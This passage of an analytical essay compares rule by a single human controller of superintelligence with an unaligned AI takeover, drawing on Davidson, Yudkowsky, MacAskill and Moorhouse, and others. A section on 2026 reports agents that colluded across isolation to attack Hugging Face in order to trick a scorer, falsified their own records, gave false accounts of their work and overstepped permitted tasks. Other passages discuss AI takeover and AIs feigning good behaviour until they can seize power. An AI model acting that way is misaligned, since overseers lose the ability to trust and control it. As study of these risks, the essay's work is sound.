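A commenter on Davidson's essay doubts that people's basic needs can be met once and for all. Two hundred years ago, nobody would have called air conditioning a necessity, and a billionaire may think he needs staff to clean his mansion. People in wealthy countries mostly keep seeking more and seldom share much with strangers. The commenter suggests modeling this with logarithmic utility, in which an extra dollar always adds something.

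This reply weakens Davidson's point but not the small-weight calculation, which already assumes that the controller always wants more. He keeps 99.9 percent and would like the rest, but he wants others to be fed slightly more than he wants that last 0.1 percent. The reply matters for a controller who gives others no weight, because if his wants are endless, he always has a use for their land and the materials in their cities.

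Another commenter on Davidson's essay describes a want that could absorb almost any quantity of resources. A ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows might convert all the matter he could reach into stores of energy, to delay the time when the universe has no usable energy left. He could never take his survival for granted in Inglehart's sense. Even as the richest being in history, he would face a kind of scarcity, because every star he left for others would shorten his life.

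Few people seem to want anything like this now. Most would probably settle for a few million years, which would leave plenty for everyone else. But a controller would have a powerful adviser and a long time to develop larger ambitions.

### What abundance cannot supply

The calculation fails if w is zero, because zero multiplied by any amount of growth is still zero. A severe psychopath may have a w of zero, and many people might give zero weight to digital minds they regard as mere software.

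Growth is dangerous if the controller wants to punish people. Suppose he counts the suffering of people he considers evil as a good, with a weight of 0.001, and values each doubling of the resources he spends on it equally. He would then spend 0.1 percent of his resources on making them suffer. At a million times today's output, that would be a thousand times what the world now produces. He could also be giving other people $14 million a year each, and might think of himself as both generous and just. Given how many survey participants wanted to create hell, this combination of generosity and punishment isn't far-fetched.

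A ruler's desire for power affects what he gives people more than how much he gives them. He might supply food, medicine and beautiful houses but withhold anything that would let people act without his permission, such as their own AI systems or a way to leave. If he wants obedience, he has a reason to give them goods instead of money, because wealth they can spend as they like is a form of power. People could live in luxury and still have no hope of changing the rules.

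Rank is scarce by nature. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that as societies get richer, people compete more for positional goods, whose value depends on others not having them. A growing economy can give everyone a car, but neither it nor a superintelligence could put everyone in the top tenth.

Even a slight concern with rank can cancel a small amount of care. Suppose the controller also enjoys having more than other people, and gives the ratio x ÷ y a weight of r. He now maximizes

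ln x + w × ln y + r × ln(x ÷ y) = (1 + r) × ln x + (w − r) × ln y.

If r is greater than w, the last term is negative and he is better off when others are poorer. With w at 0.001, r only has to exceed 0.001. Greater output doesn't help, because the condition doesn't depend on output.

Many people do care this much about relative position. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked staff and students at a school of public health to choose between two hypothetical worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to earn more than others. They had no real money at stake, but a controller would also sacrifice nothing, since he could impoverish others without giving up any of his own comforts.

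The formula probably overstates how long a desire for rank would last. A man who owns 999 times as much as everyone else put together may not enjoy owning 9,999 times as much, and once he stops caring about the difference, even his slight concern for others can guide what he does. People can also compete for rank in many areas at once. One neighbour can be the best cook in the street and another the best chess player, and a rich society has room for many such contests.

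Neither consideration helps much if two or three people control superintelligences. Each could compare himself with the others, and wanting to own more than they do would give him a reason to seize resources he didn't need. A sole controller might instead compare himself with past emperors, or with his own subjects in the things he cared about most. For example, if he wanted to be the greatest composer who ever lived, he could forbid his subjects to write music, even while making them all rich.

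## Whether shared values still agree after reflection

Defenders of the argument from shared values can concede that people's present values are unsafe and rely instead on reflection, the process by which a person would revise his values given more knowledge, time and argument. If reflection led everyone to much the same values, it would hardly matter which human was in control. For example, a controller who forbade his subjects to write music might find, after enough thought, that he cared more about hearing great music than about being its greatest composer. A superintelligence could help him reflect by correcting his facts, pointing out contradictions and offering arguments that no human has thought of.

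### What people would want if they knew more

The classic form of this hope comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should carry out the extrapolated volition of all humankind. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The wish to be a better person can rule out a good deal of violence. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the killing would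 horrify him once his hatred had faded, Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky allowed that people's extrapolated wishes might still conflict. His proposed AI would act where many people strongly agreed and few strongly objected. This differs from a majority vote because a firm preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It would leave options open where wishes diverged. If wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail "visibly and safely". Yudkowsky was already unsure whether all these rules belonged in the starting design. In a remark quoted on LessWrong's page about *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explains that "coherent" refers to the parts of a volition the AI should act on.

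Much of the protection in this scheme comes from including everyone. If an AI extrapolated only its controller, nobody else's objections would count. The result might also be worse for the controller. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include people's influence on each other, rather than model who someone would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell. A controller who no longer needed anyone might be similarly isolated.

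Even including everyone doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20 percent of people would turn out to be nice after extrapolation. The other 80 percent wouldn't vote to send themselves to hell, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, because they would lose nothing by it. He thought most people probably do wish to be better, but admitted that this was only intuition. He also refused to rule out the bad result in advance, because programmers who fixed the answer would be taking over the world. Instead, he suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the process, a role that a sole controller would have to fill himself.

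### Agreement on means and on ends

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that moral agreement today is a poor reason to expect agreement after reflection, because much of it is about means, such as health and wealth. They illustrate this with two theories of wellbeing. Hedonists think a life goes well when it feels good, while preference theorists think it goes well when people get what they want. The table gives invented scores for how much four changes would improve someone's life on each theory.

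| Change to a person's life | Hedonist's score | Preference theorist's score |
|---|---|---|
| Curing a painful disease | 10 | 10 |
| Escaping poverty | 8 | 9 |
| Endless bliss with hardly any preferences left | 1,000 | −20 |
| Centuries of chosen projects, many of them gruelling | 40 | 1,000 |

While only the first two changes are possible, hedonists and preference theorists will support the same hospitals and aid programmes. Once a superintelligence makes the other two possible, a hedonist would choose endless bliss for everyone, which a preference theorist would consider worse than leaving people as they were.

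Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform, as when the Mormon church gave up polygamy. And people have done very little reflection so far, so their values may move further apart as they do more. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who set out from the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart. After 10 metres they are less than 2 metres apart, but after 100 miles they are about 17 miles apart.

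The comparison assumes flat ground. If the ground sloped down into a valley, people could start far apart and still meet at the bottom. Moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, have some reason to expect people to converge in this way. But MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect the moral truth would seem alien to most people, who might then refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are no such moral facts, it is hard to see what would make everyone converge. Even two people who decided to maximize happiness would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

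Carlsmith asks how much people's values would differ once each person had resolved their inner conflicts and gained the power to reshape the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that an AI that behaves well in familiar situations might, on reflection, settle its conflicting drives in almost any direction, since many different sets of goals are internally consistent. Carlsmith extends this worry to humans, whose minds are also a mess of conflicting drives. He compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering. They often think alike and belong to the same communities, but with enough power the classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might empty it.

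People have similar bodies and genes and much of the same upbringing, which an AI does not share. Carlsmith accepts this, but says the claim that these similarities are enough to make people converge is a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. That seems right, but nobody has shown that people would diverge as widely as the utilitarians either, and most people aren't trying to push a single theory to its limit.

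### Wanting what is good, whatever it is

Agreement about what is good would help only if the controller acted on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish between wanting particular things that one thinks are good and wanting whatever turns out to be good. Philosophers call the first wanting the good *de re* and the second wanting it *de dicto*. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would switch after learning that something else was better, she wants to do what is best; otherwise, she wants to help the poor.

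MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people today mostly want particular things, including power for themselves. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they would think the money should go to strangers, but few people would cancel the present for that reason. A controller might likewise see his wiser self as an undesirable stranger. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them only how to put it into practice, and he might use his AI the same way. An argument that would persuade him after a million years of thought also might not persuade him this week. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

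Such stubbornness could be good for the controller's subjects. A controller who simply didn't want people to suffer would resist even clever arguments for making them suffer, while one who wanted to do whatever is good could accept a mistaken argument for cruelty and act on it. But a controller who simply wanted heretics to burn would be just as hard to talk out of it.

### What better advisers could correct

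Optimists can reply that much moral disagreement is really about facts, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Other disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. A superintelligence could correct such errors. It could also simulate a person reflecting for millions of years from many starting points, then report the conclusions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom they quote, compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, and suggests that philosophy has progressed slowly because human brains are badly suited to it.

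Better advice could prevent some of the worst things a controller might do. Himmler's case for genocide rested on a false belief about Jews, and a controller who listened to accurate advice would be much less likely to kill out of misplaced fear.

However, correcting false beliefs prevents only the harm that depends on them. A controller who wants his enemies to suffer for what they have done may have all his facts right. Hatred can also produce false beliefs, as in Fred's story about Steve, and someone who wants an excuse can usually find another when the first one fails.

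Yudkowsky also replies to people who think humans are too rotten for extrapolation to help. He argues that anyone who calls people rotten is judging them by a better standard that a human mind came up with, so extrapolation might find that standard in people and build on it. This is a good reason to think that humanity as a whole could become kinder, but a particular controller might not have that standard, or might not want to live up to it.

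### Values that may survive reflection

*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, by David Althaus, argues that malevolence and fanaticism could survive long reflection. Some people with sadistic or callous urges would get rid of them if they could, but others approve of these urges and see empathy as weakness, so becoming more like the people they want to be could make them crueller. A fanatic might similarly want to be more devout and less open to doubt. Althaus quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who expects some people to want an AI "to help me promote that religion, not to help me question it".

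A fanatic might keep his false beliefs even with a superintelligent adviser. *David Althaus's Shortform* suggests that some fanatics might regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and use their AI to make reality fit the beliefs instead. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* imagines a theocratic ruler who has had thousands of people tortured and executed, and who gains access to a superintelligence in 2040. Accepting the truth would mean seeing his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities, and an AI acting in his interests might try to spare him that.

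Yudkowsky's procedure could avoid part of this problem, because it would work out what the ruler would want if he knew the truth, even if he couldn't bear to hear it. But an intent-aligned AI does what its controller wants now. The ruler would have to ask for the procedure and then accept a result he might hate, and the people who most need correcting are probably among the least likely to ask.

Many ordinary people also say they wouldn't let evidence decide what they believe. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, around 20 percent of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should be based on evidence. About 30 percent of Americans would side with their religion if science contradicted it, and more than 90 percent of Pakistanis say that religion is always right in such conflicts. These answers are weak evidence of cruelty, since people can hold gentle beliefs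 just as firmly. Nobody knows how the same people would respond to an adviser who could patiently answer every objection.

### Trade between people with different values

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a nearly ideal future is most likely to come from trade between people who still disagree, rather than from everyone converging on the same values. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar society, and a minority wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. If there were a billion of those other galaxies, the minority would give up only about a billionth of the total, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

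Trade could also protect beings that most people ignore. If most owners of digital workers cared little about the workers' welfare, and treating them well cost little, a minority who did care, even a tiny one, could pay the owners to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider cases in which as few as one person in a million, weighted by power, has the right values and acts on them. If power were spread evenly, about 8,000 people today would fit that description and could begin to bargain. If a single controller were chosen at random instead, the chance of choosing one of those people would be one in a million.

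A sole controller has no need to trade because he already owns or can take whatever others might offer. If treating his digital workers well required him to give up one star, the people who care about those workers would have no star to give him in return. He could still treat the workers well out of kindness, but then their treatment would again depend on his values, which trade was supposed to avoid.

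A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that if people with different values were a danger in themselves, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which seems absurd. The objection is a good one as long as power is spread out, because a child with unusual values will grow up to live and work among other people and is very unlikely to be able to overrule them all. Carlsmith thinks the problem has as much to do with the balance of power as with values.

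Spreading power out has dangers too. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. Even if people rarely carried out such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good that trade achieved. A controller without rivals would have no one to exchange threats with. Trade also requires people who are willing to bargain, as well as divided power, and fanatics may see any compromise as betrayal. Althaus suggests that future disputes may be more about people's ultimate goals than about practical matters such as creating jobs, which could make deals impossible.

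### The best futures and the worst

People who write about reflection often merge two questions, whether it would secure the best futures and whether it would exclude the worst. MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly address the first. MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is only 5 to 10 percent of what it could be, though a world could lack 95 percent of the possible value and still be far better than today's. Hedonists and preference theorists disagree about the value of endless bliss, but neither view implies that torture is good for its own sake.

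How much people converge after reflection doesn't determine how many of them stay above the floor. Suppose 1,000 possible controllers reflect and reach 1,000 different ideals, 990 of which rule out torture. They haven't converged at all, but 99 percent of them are safe in this respect. If 990 of them instead reached the same benevolent ideal and the other ten wanted to build a hell, they would have converged almost completely, but the share who are safe would still be 99 percent.

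The floor depends on whether reflection would change the few people whose present values are most dangerous. Reflection would probably help with those who are frightened or misinformed, but much less with those who enjoy cruelty or think their enemies deserve endless pain. Althaus accordingly says that his worry about fanatics matters much more for avoiding astronomical suffering than for reaching the best futures.

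Reflection could also make a decent person dangerous. Most people who hate suffering would never think of killing everyone to end it, partly because they have never followed the idea to its conclusion. A controller could start out with ordinary compassion, spend a thousand years reasoning carefully with his AI, and decide that a universe without life would be better because nothing in it would suffer.

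## Human control compared with an unaligned superintelligence

A human controller who ended all life out of compassion would leave the universe as empty of people as a paperclip maximizer would. Few controllers would want that, but some might cause disasters that an AI with no interest in people never would. Whether human control is better than an unaligned superintelligence depends on which disasters each makes likely and how bad those disasters are.

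### Four kinds of disaster

The main bad outcomes are extinction, permanent oppression, wasted potential and astronomical suffering. Extinction is much less likely under a human controller than under an unaligned superintelligence, because most humans want other people around, whether for love, company or obedience. An AI with alien goals could kill everyone without ill will, because people take up land and materials it could use and might try to switch it off.

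Permanent oppression is more likely under a human than under an unaligned superintelligence, because a ruler who enjoys obedience needs subjects, while a paperclip maximizer gains nothing from having them. This comparison is a little unfair to humans, since it counts an AI that kills everyone as avoiding oppression.

Potential goes to waste when people survive but their future falls far short of what it could have been. An AI that turned the galaxies into paperclips would waste nearly everything. A human controller would probably save something, if only a pleasant life for the people he liked, but he might leave the rest of the universe empty or fill it with monuments. Human values therefore reduce this waste too, though less than they reduce the risk of extinction.

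Human values could plausibly make astronomical suffering more likely too. An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to torture them for the sake of it, because torture uses energy and materials that could go toward its own goal, such as making paperclips. Humans have many reasons to make others suffer, and a commenter on Davidson's essay lists religious dogma, notions of justice, envy, revenge, sadism, curiosity and the wish to keep others in their place. The commenter adds that causing suffering, unlike gaining money or power, doesn't help with most other goals, so most AIs would not adopt it as a goal unless someone trained them to. Some people might adopt it, given how many survey participants wanted to create hell.

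An unaligned AI could still cause suffering without wanting it. It might run huge numbers of sentient digital workers, or threaten to torture people to extract concessions from someone who cares about them. Suffering could also result if the AI's goals closely resembled human ones. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that builds people a small habitable world and grants all their apparent wishes, including those for spite and vengeance. They offer this as an illustration and expect the real outcome to be stranger, but it suggests that an AI with half-human values could cause more suffering than a completely alien one.

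### Why Davidson expects kinder AIs

Davidson compares a human who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over by itself, and tentatively concludes that the AI takeover would be less bad. He first argues that humans on average fall far short of their own moral standards, while the AIs he was using in early 2025 struck him as patient, honest, open-minded and selfless.

He attributes the difference to how humans and AIs acquire their values. Evolution favored selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors whenever these helped them survive and reproduce. Children are still rewarded for subtler kinds of selfishness as they grow up, because nobody can watch them constantly or read their thoughts. AI developers choose what to reward. They can monitor an AI's actions and even some of its reasoning, and they devote a great deal of training to making it kind.

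Davidson also expects a superintelligent AI to be more competent than a human ruler, and calls this "a very big deal". For example, the AI would be less likely to blunder in a contest of threats. He concedes that a human who followed an AI's advice could do equally well.

The weak point in Davidson's account of training is that developers reward AIs for appearing nice. He accepts that developers may increasingly reward successful tricks as AIs become more capable than the people checking their work. One of his commenters argues that any sufficiently clever AI would behave well until it could take over, whatever its goals, so training could not tell a kind one from a paperclip maximizer. Another commenter compares AIs to chain restaurants, which often give better service than independent ones because they have more reputation to lose.

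Both objections resemble the problem of judging a future controller by how he behaves while courts and colleagues can still punish him. Good conduct under constraint is weak evidence of how a human or an AI would behave without it. But we know that some humans have stayed decent with a good deal of power, while no AI has yet held comparable power.

### What a takeover reveals about values

Davidson compares the humans and AIs that would try to take over the world, because the average human doesn't try and presumably the average AI wouldn't either. A takeover is evidence of bad values in both cases. In a human it suggests dark traits, and in an AI it suggests that its developers failed to give it the values they wanted.

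His graph shows two bell curves, one for humans and one for AIs. Better values are further to the right. The AI curve has a higher average but is much wider, because we know roughly how human values vary but little about what future AIs will want. A vertical line marks how bad someone's values must be before they would seize power. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which only humans and AIs with values below −1 take over.

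| | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole group | 0 | 1 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1 | 3 |
| Share below −1 | 16% | 25% |
| Average of those below −1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |

AIs are better on average, but the AIs that take over are worse than the humans who do, because their wider curve includes many more extreme cases. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens whenever the AIs' spread is above about 1.25, well below the 3 assumed here.

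Stronger selection among humans could cancel the difference. If only humans below −2.5 (about one person in 160) seized power, they would also average −2.8. So the graph can support either conclusion, depending on how uncertain we are about AI values and how ruthless a person has to be to seize power.

### Respect for rules

Davidson then says that the line on his graph is "not quite the right way to think about it", because respect for rules is mostly what keeps people from seizing power, whatever their goals. The nearest equivalent in an AI is corrigibility, a willingness to let humans correct it or switch it off. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that training for corrigibility had failed, but only moderate evidence that the AI's goals were bad.

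How much this matters depends on how strongly respect for rules correlates with good goals. Suppose both traits follow bell curves, and the 16 percent of humans and of AIs with the least respect for rules seize power. The average and spread of goals among all humans and among all AIs are the same as before. The table shows how good the goals of those who seize power would be at different correlations between the two traits.

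| Correlation between respect for rules and good goals | Humans who take over | AIs that take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −1.3 |

The AIs do better as long as the correlation is below about one third. The correlation may also differ between humans and AIs. In people, contempt for rules and lack of care often go together, as in psychopathy, but developers might teach AIs good goals and fail to teach them obedience. If the correlation were 0.5 for humans and 0.2 for AIs, the AIs would score 0.1 and the humans −0.8.

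Davidson also discounts the graph because he doubts that AIs will care about alien things. He thinks humans and AIs divide the world into much the same concepts. A commenter replies that AIs often learn goals nobody intended, and gives the example of a system that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers, because doctors often photograph tumours next to one. That goal is easy to describe in human terms, but the commenter expects the mistakes of more complex systems to be harder to recognise.

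If Davidson is right about this, another part of his case is weaker. He says an AI with alien values would not be sadistic or vengeful. The more human an AI's goals are, the less we can assume this, and we would have to trust its developers to have left those motives out.

### How AIs behaved in 2026

Davidson's premise that AIs are kind and honest looks less secure after 2026. The most serious evidence comes from an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face.

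Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents had found a way to cheat on the test but feared that the automatic scorer would disqualify them for it. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They also tried to falsify records of their own actions, although they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

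Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents were eager to help their peers even when it didn't help with their own tasks. Some risked failing so that the group could learn something, often after others pressed them to. This looks a lot like parochial altruism, since the agents cooperated generously with one another at an outsider's expense. But *Brief independent investigation* quotes an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

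In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks.

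Davidson had warned that future AIs would spend much more of their training on tasks such as programming, where an automatic signal rewards success. This could teach them to be productive but not kind, and an AI with such drives might use the future for something of almost no value to humans. The GPT-6.1 results fit that warning, but OpenAI had not yet established what caused them.

Later results were mixed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes a comparison by the security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The 0.8 percent figure may understate how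 often the model cheats, because OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being tested.

These accounts give us reason to lower the average that Davidson assigned to AIs, though they don't show that AIs are worse than people, who also cheat when it benefits them. The gap between models supports his assumption that AI values vary widely. Both points make an AI takeover look worse. The accounts do less to weaken his claim about cruelty, since nothing in them suggests that the agents wanted anyone to suffer.

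### Why many people still prefer a human ruler

Several of Davidson's commenters think a human takeover would clearly be better than an AI takeover. One argues that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI that takes over has goals its developers didn't intend, many of which would lead to extinction. An opponent replies that a dictator might leave the survivors so powerless that the result would be ethically little different from extinction. The first commenter disagrees because survivors may one day live under something better, which extinction would make impossible.

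Others similarly argue that recovery is possible under a human ruler, who can die, change his mind or come to love someone. One reader objects that the ruler would ask his AI how to make his power permanent. The objection is serious because the dictatorships that people have recovered from all depended on mortal rulers and unreliable officials. Recovery remains possible under a human controller, but how likely it is depends on whether he wants to prevent it.

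Some of the disagreement is about how hard it is to align AI. One commenter thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy, because an AI that took over would then probably have fairly good values. If alignment is hard, the AI's values could be almost anything. The commenter expected AI companies to rely more on training that rewards results, which would make alignment harder, and the reports from 2026 give that view some support.

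Soares is much more optimistic about humans than Davidson is. He has guessed at the odds of different futures if humans never built superintelligence and no aliens interfered, and they work out to roughly an 82 percent chance of some kind of utopia and about a 1 percent chance of a future worse than an empty universe. He expects a superintelligence aligned with human ideals to do better still, and an unaligned one to kill everyone and do something boring with the universe. He stresses that all his numbers are rough.

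His optimism doesn't easily extend to a single human controller. He defines an aligned superintelligence as one that pursues what humanity would ideally want, which could be very different from one that obeys a particular person. His hopes for humans without superintelligence also depend on groups being free to leave a failing society and try something new, a freedom that a sole controller could take away. Without it, he sees a big chance that humanity would fall into a bad state and stay there.

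### Whether being human is what matters

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, doubts that human control is morally better. People who prefer it usually assume that other humans share their values. Barnett points out that a person today also belongs to other categories, such as intelligent beings and beings who learned from twenty-first-century culture. AIs belong to both, while a twelfth-century peasant belongs only to the first. Barnett asks why being human in particular should make someone's values trustworthy.

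He also argues that evolution didn't design humans to maximize anyone's welfare, while companies train AIs to please their customers, which seems closer to that aim. Some humans would use the universe to create as much happiness as possible, and some AIs might too. He thinks anyone who expects AIs to create less value needs to name a difference between humans and AIs that makes this likely.

His critics give several reasons to expect human control to be better than AI control. Humans are similar in how their brains learn and how they grow up, so they have some reason to expect to agree after reflection. If AIs disempowered humanity despite training meant to prevent it, their developers evidently had little control over the AIs' values. A takeover would probably also involve lying, stealing and killing, which an AI with good values would be less willing to do. One critic guessed that human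 control would be about four times as good as AI control, and that the critic's own control would be about three times as good as human control in general. Most people would probably say something similar about themselves, which is a reason to be wary of any controller's confidence in his own values.

Barnett and Soares also disagree about what an AI civilization would be worth. Soares thinks unaligned superintelligences would very probably not be conscious, in which case their civilization could contain no happiness. If he is wrong, an AI takeover might kill every human and still lead to a future full of beings whose lives go well.

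### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

Another option besides a human controller or an unaligned superintelligence is to hand decisions to morally reflective AIs. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that humanity should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided they reason carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. The blogger thinks such AIs could be wiser and more virtuous than people. Nearly every past society made terrible moral errors, and nearly all future beings may be digital minds whose interests humans could easily ignore.

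The proposal requires AIs to show strong evidence of alignment, hold stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and prove themselves on smaller decisions first. Bentham's Bulldog says that today's AIs lack such stable preferences and that it would be "extremely bad" to give a misaligned AI control of the world. This case against permanent human control therefore doesn't support letting an unaligned superintelligence take over.

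This argument relies heavily on the idea of wasted potential. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world guided by a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that an unguided world like ours would have less than a tenth of that. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding catastrophe has less reason to hand over power to AIs. The plan would let humans keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe, so humans needn't sacrifice much.

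Anyone able to build a wise and independent AI could probably also build one that obeys him, so the proposal works only if he prefers the independent one. If a company or a government made that choice for everyone, the outcome would still depend on the values of the people in charge, which the proposal is meant to prevent.

### How suffering weighs against extinction

People who agree about the probabilities can still disagree about whether human control is better. The table gives an invented set of probabilities in which a human controller is far less likely to cause extinction but ten times as likely to cause astronomical suffering.

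| Outcome | Human controller | Unaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Decent future, though perhaps a wasteful one | 70% | 10% |
| Permanent oppression | 25% | 5% |
| Extinction | 4% | 84.9% |
| Astronomical suffering | 1% | 0.1% |

If a decent future is worth 1, extinction and oppression are both worth 0, and astronomical suffering is worth −S, then the expected value is 0.70 − 0.01 × S under the human controller and 0.10 − 0.001 × S under the AI. The human is better as long as S is below about 67. Someone who thinks astronomical suffering is 10 times as bad as a decent future is good should therefore prefer the human, while someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad should prefer the AI.

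Other moral judgments change this limit. If permanent oppression is worth −1, because a life without freedom is worse than no life, the limit falls to about 44. If it is worth 0.5, because most of the oppressed would still rather live, the limit rises to about 78. Someone with Barnett's doubts might believe that a civilization of AIs that replaced humanity would be worth half as much as a decent human future, in which case the limit falls to about 20.

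People who think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would prefer the AI at these probabilities, even if it were almost certain to kill everyone. For them, and for anyone who sets S very high, the choice depends almost entirely on which option is more likely to lead to astronomical suffering.

If threats or half-human goals raised the AI's chance of causing astronomical suffering from 0.1 to 1 percent, it would equal the human's, and the human would be better at any value of S. If they raised it to 2 percent, the people who cared most about suffering would have the strongest reason to want a human in control. A difference of one or two percentage points can therefore change which controller is better, and nobody can estimate either probability that precisely.
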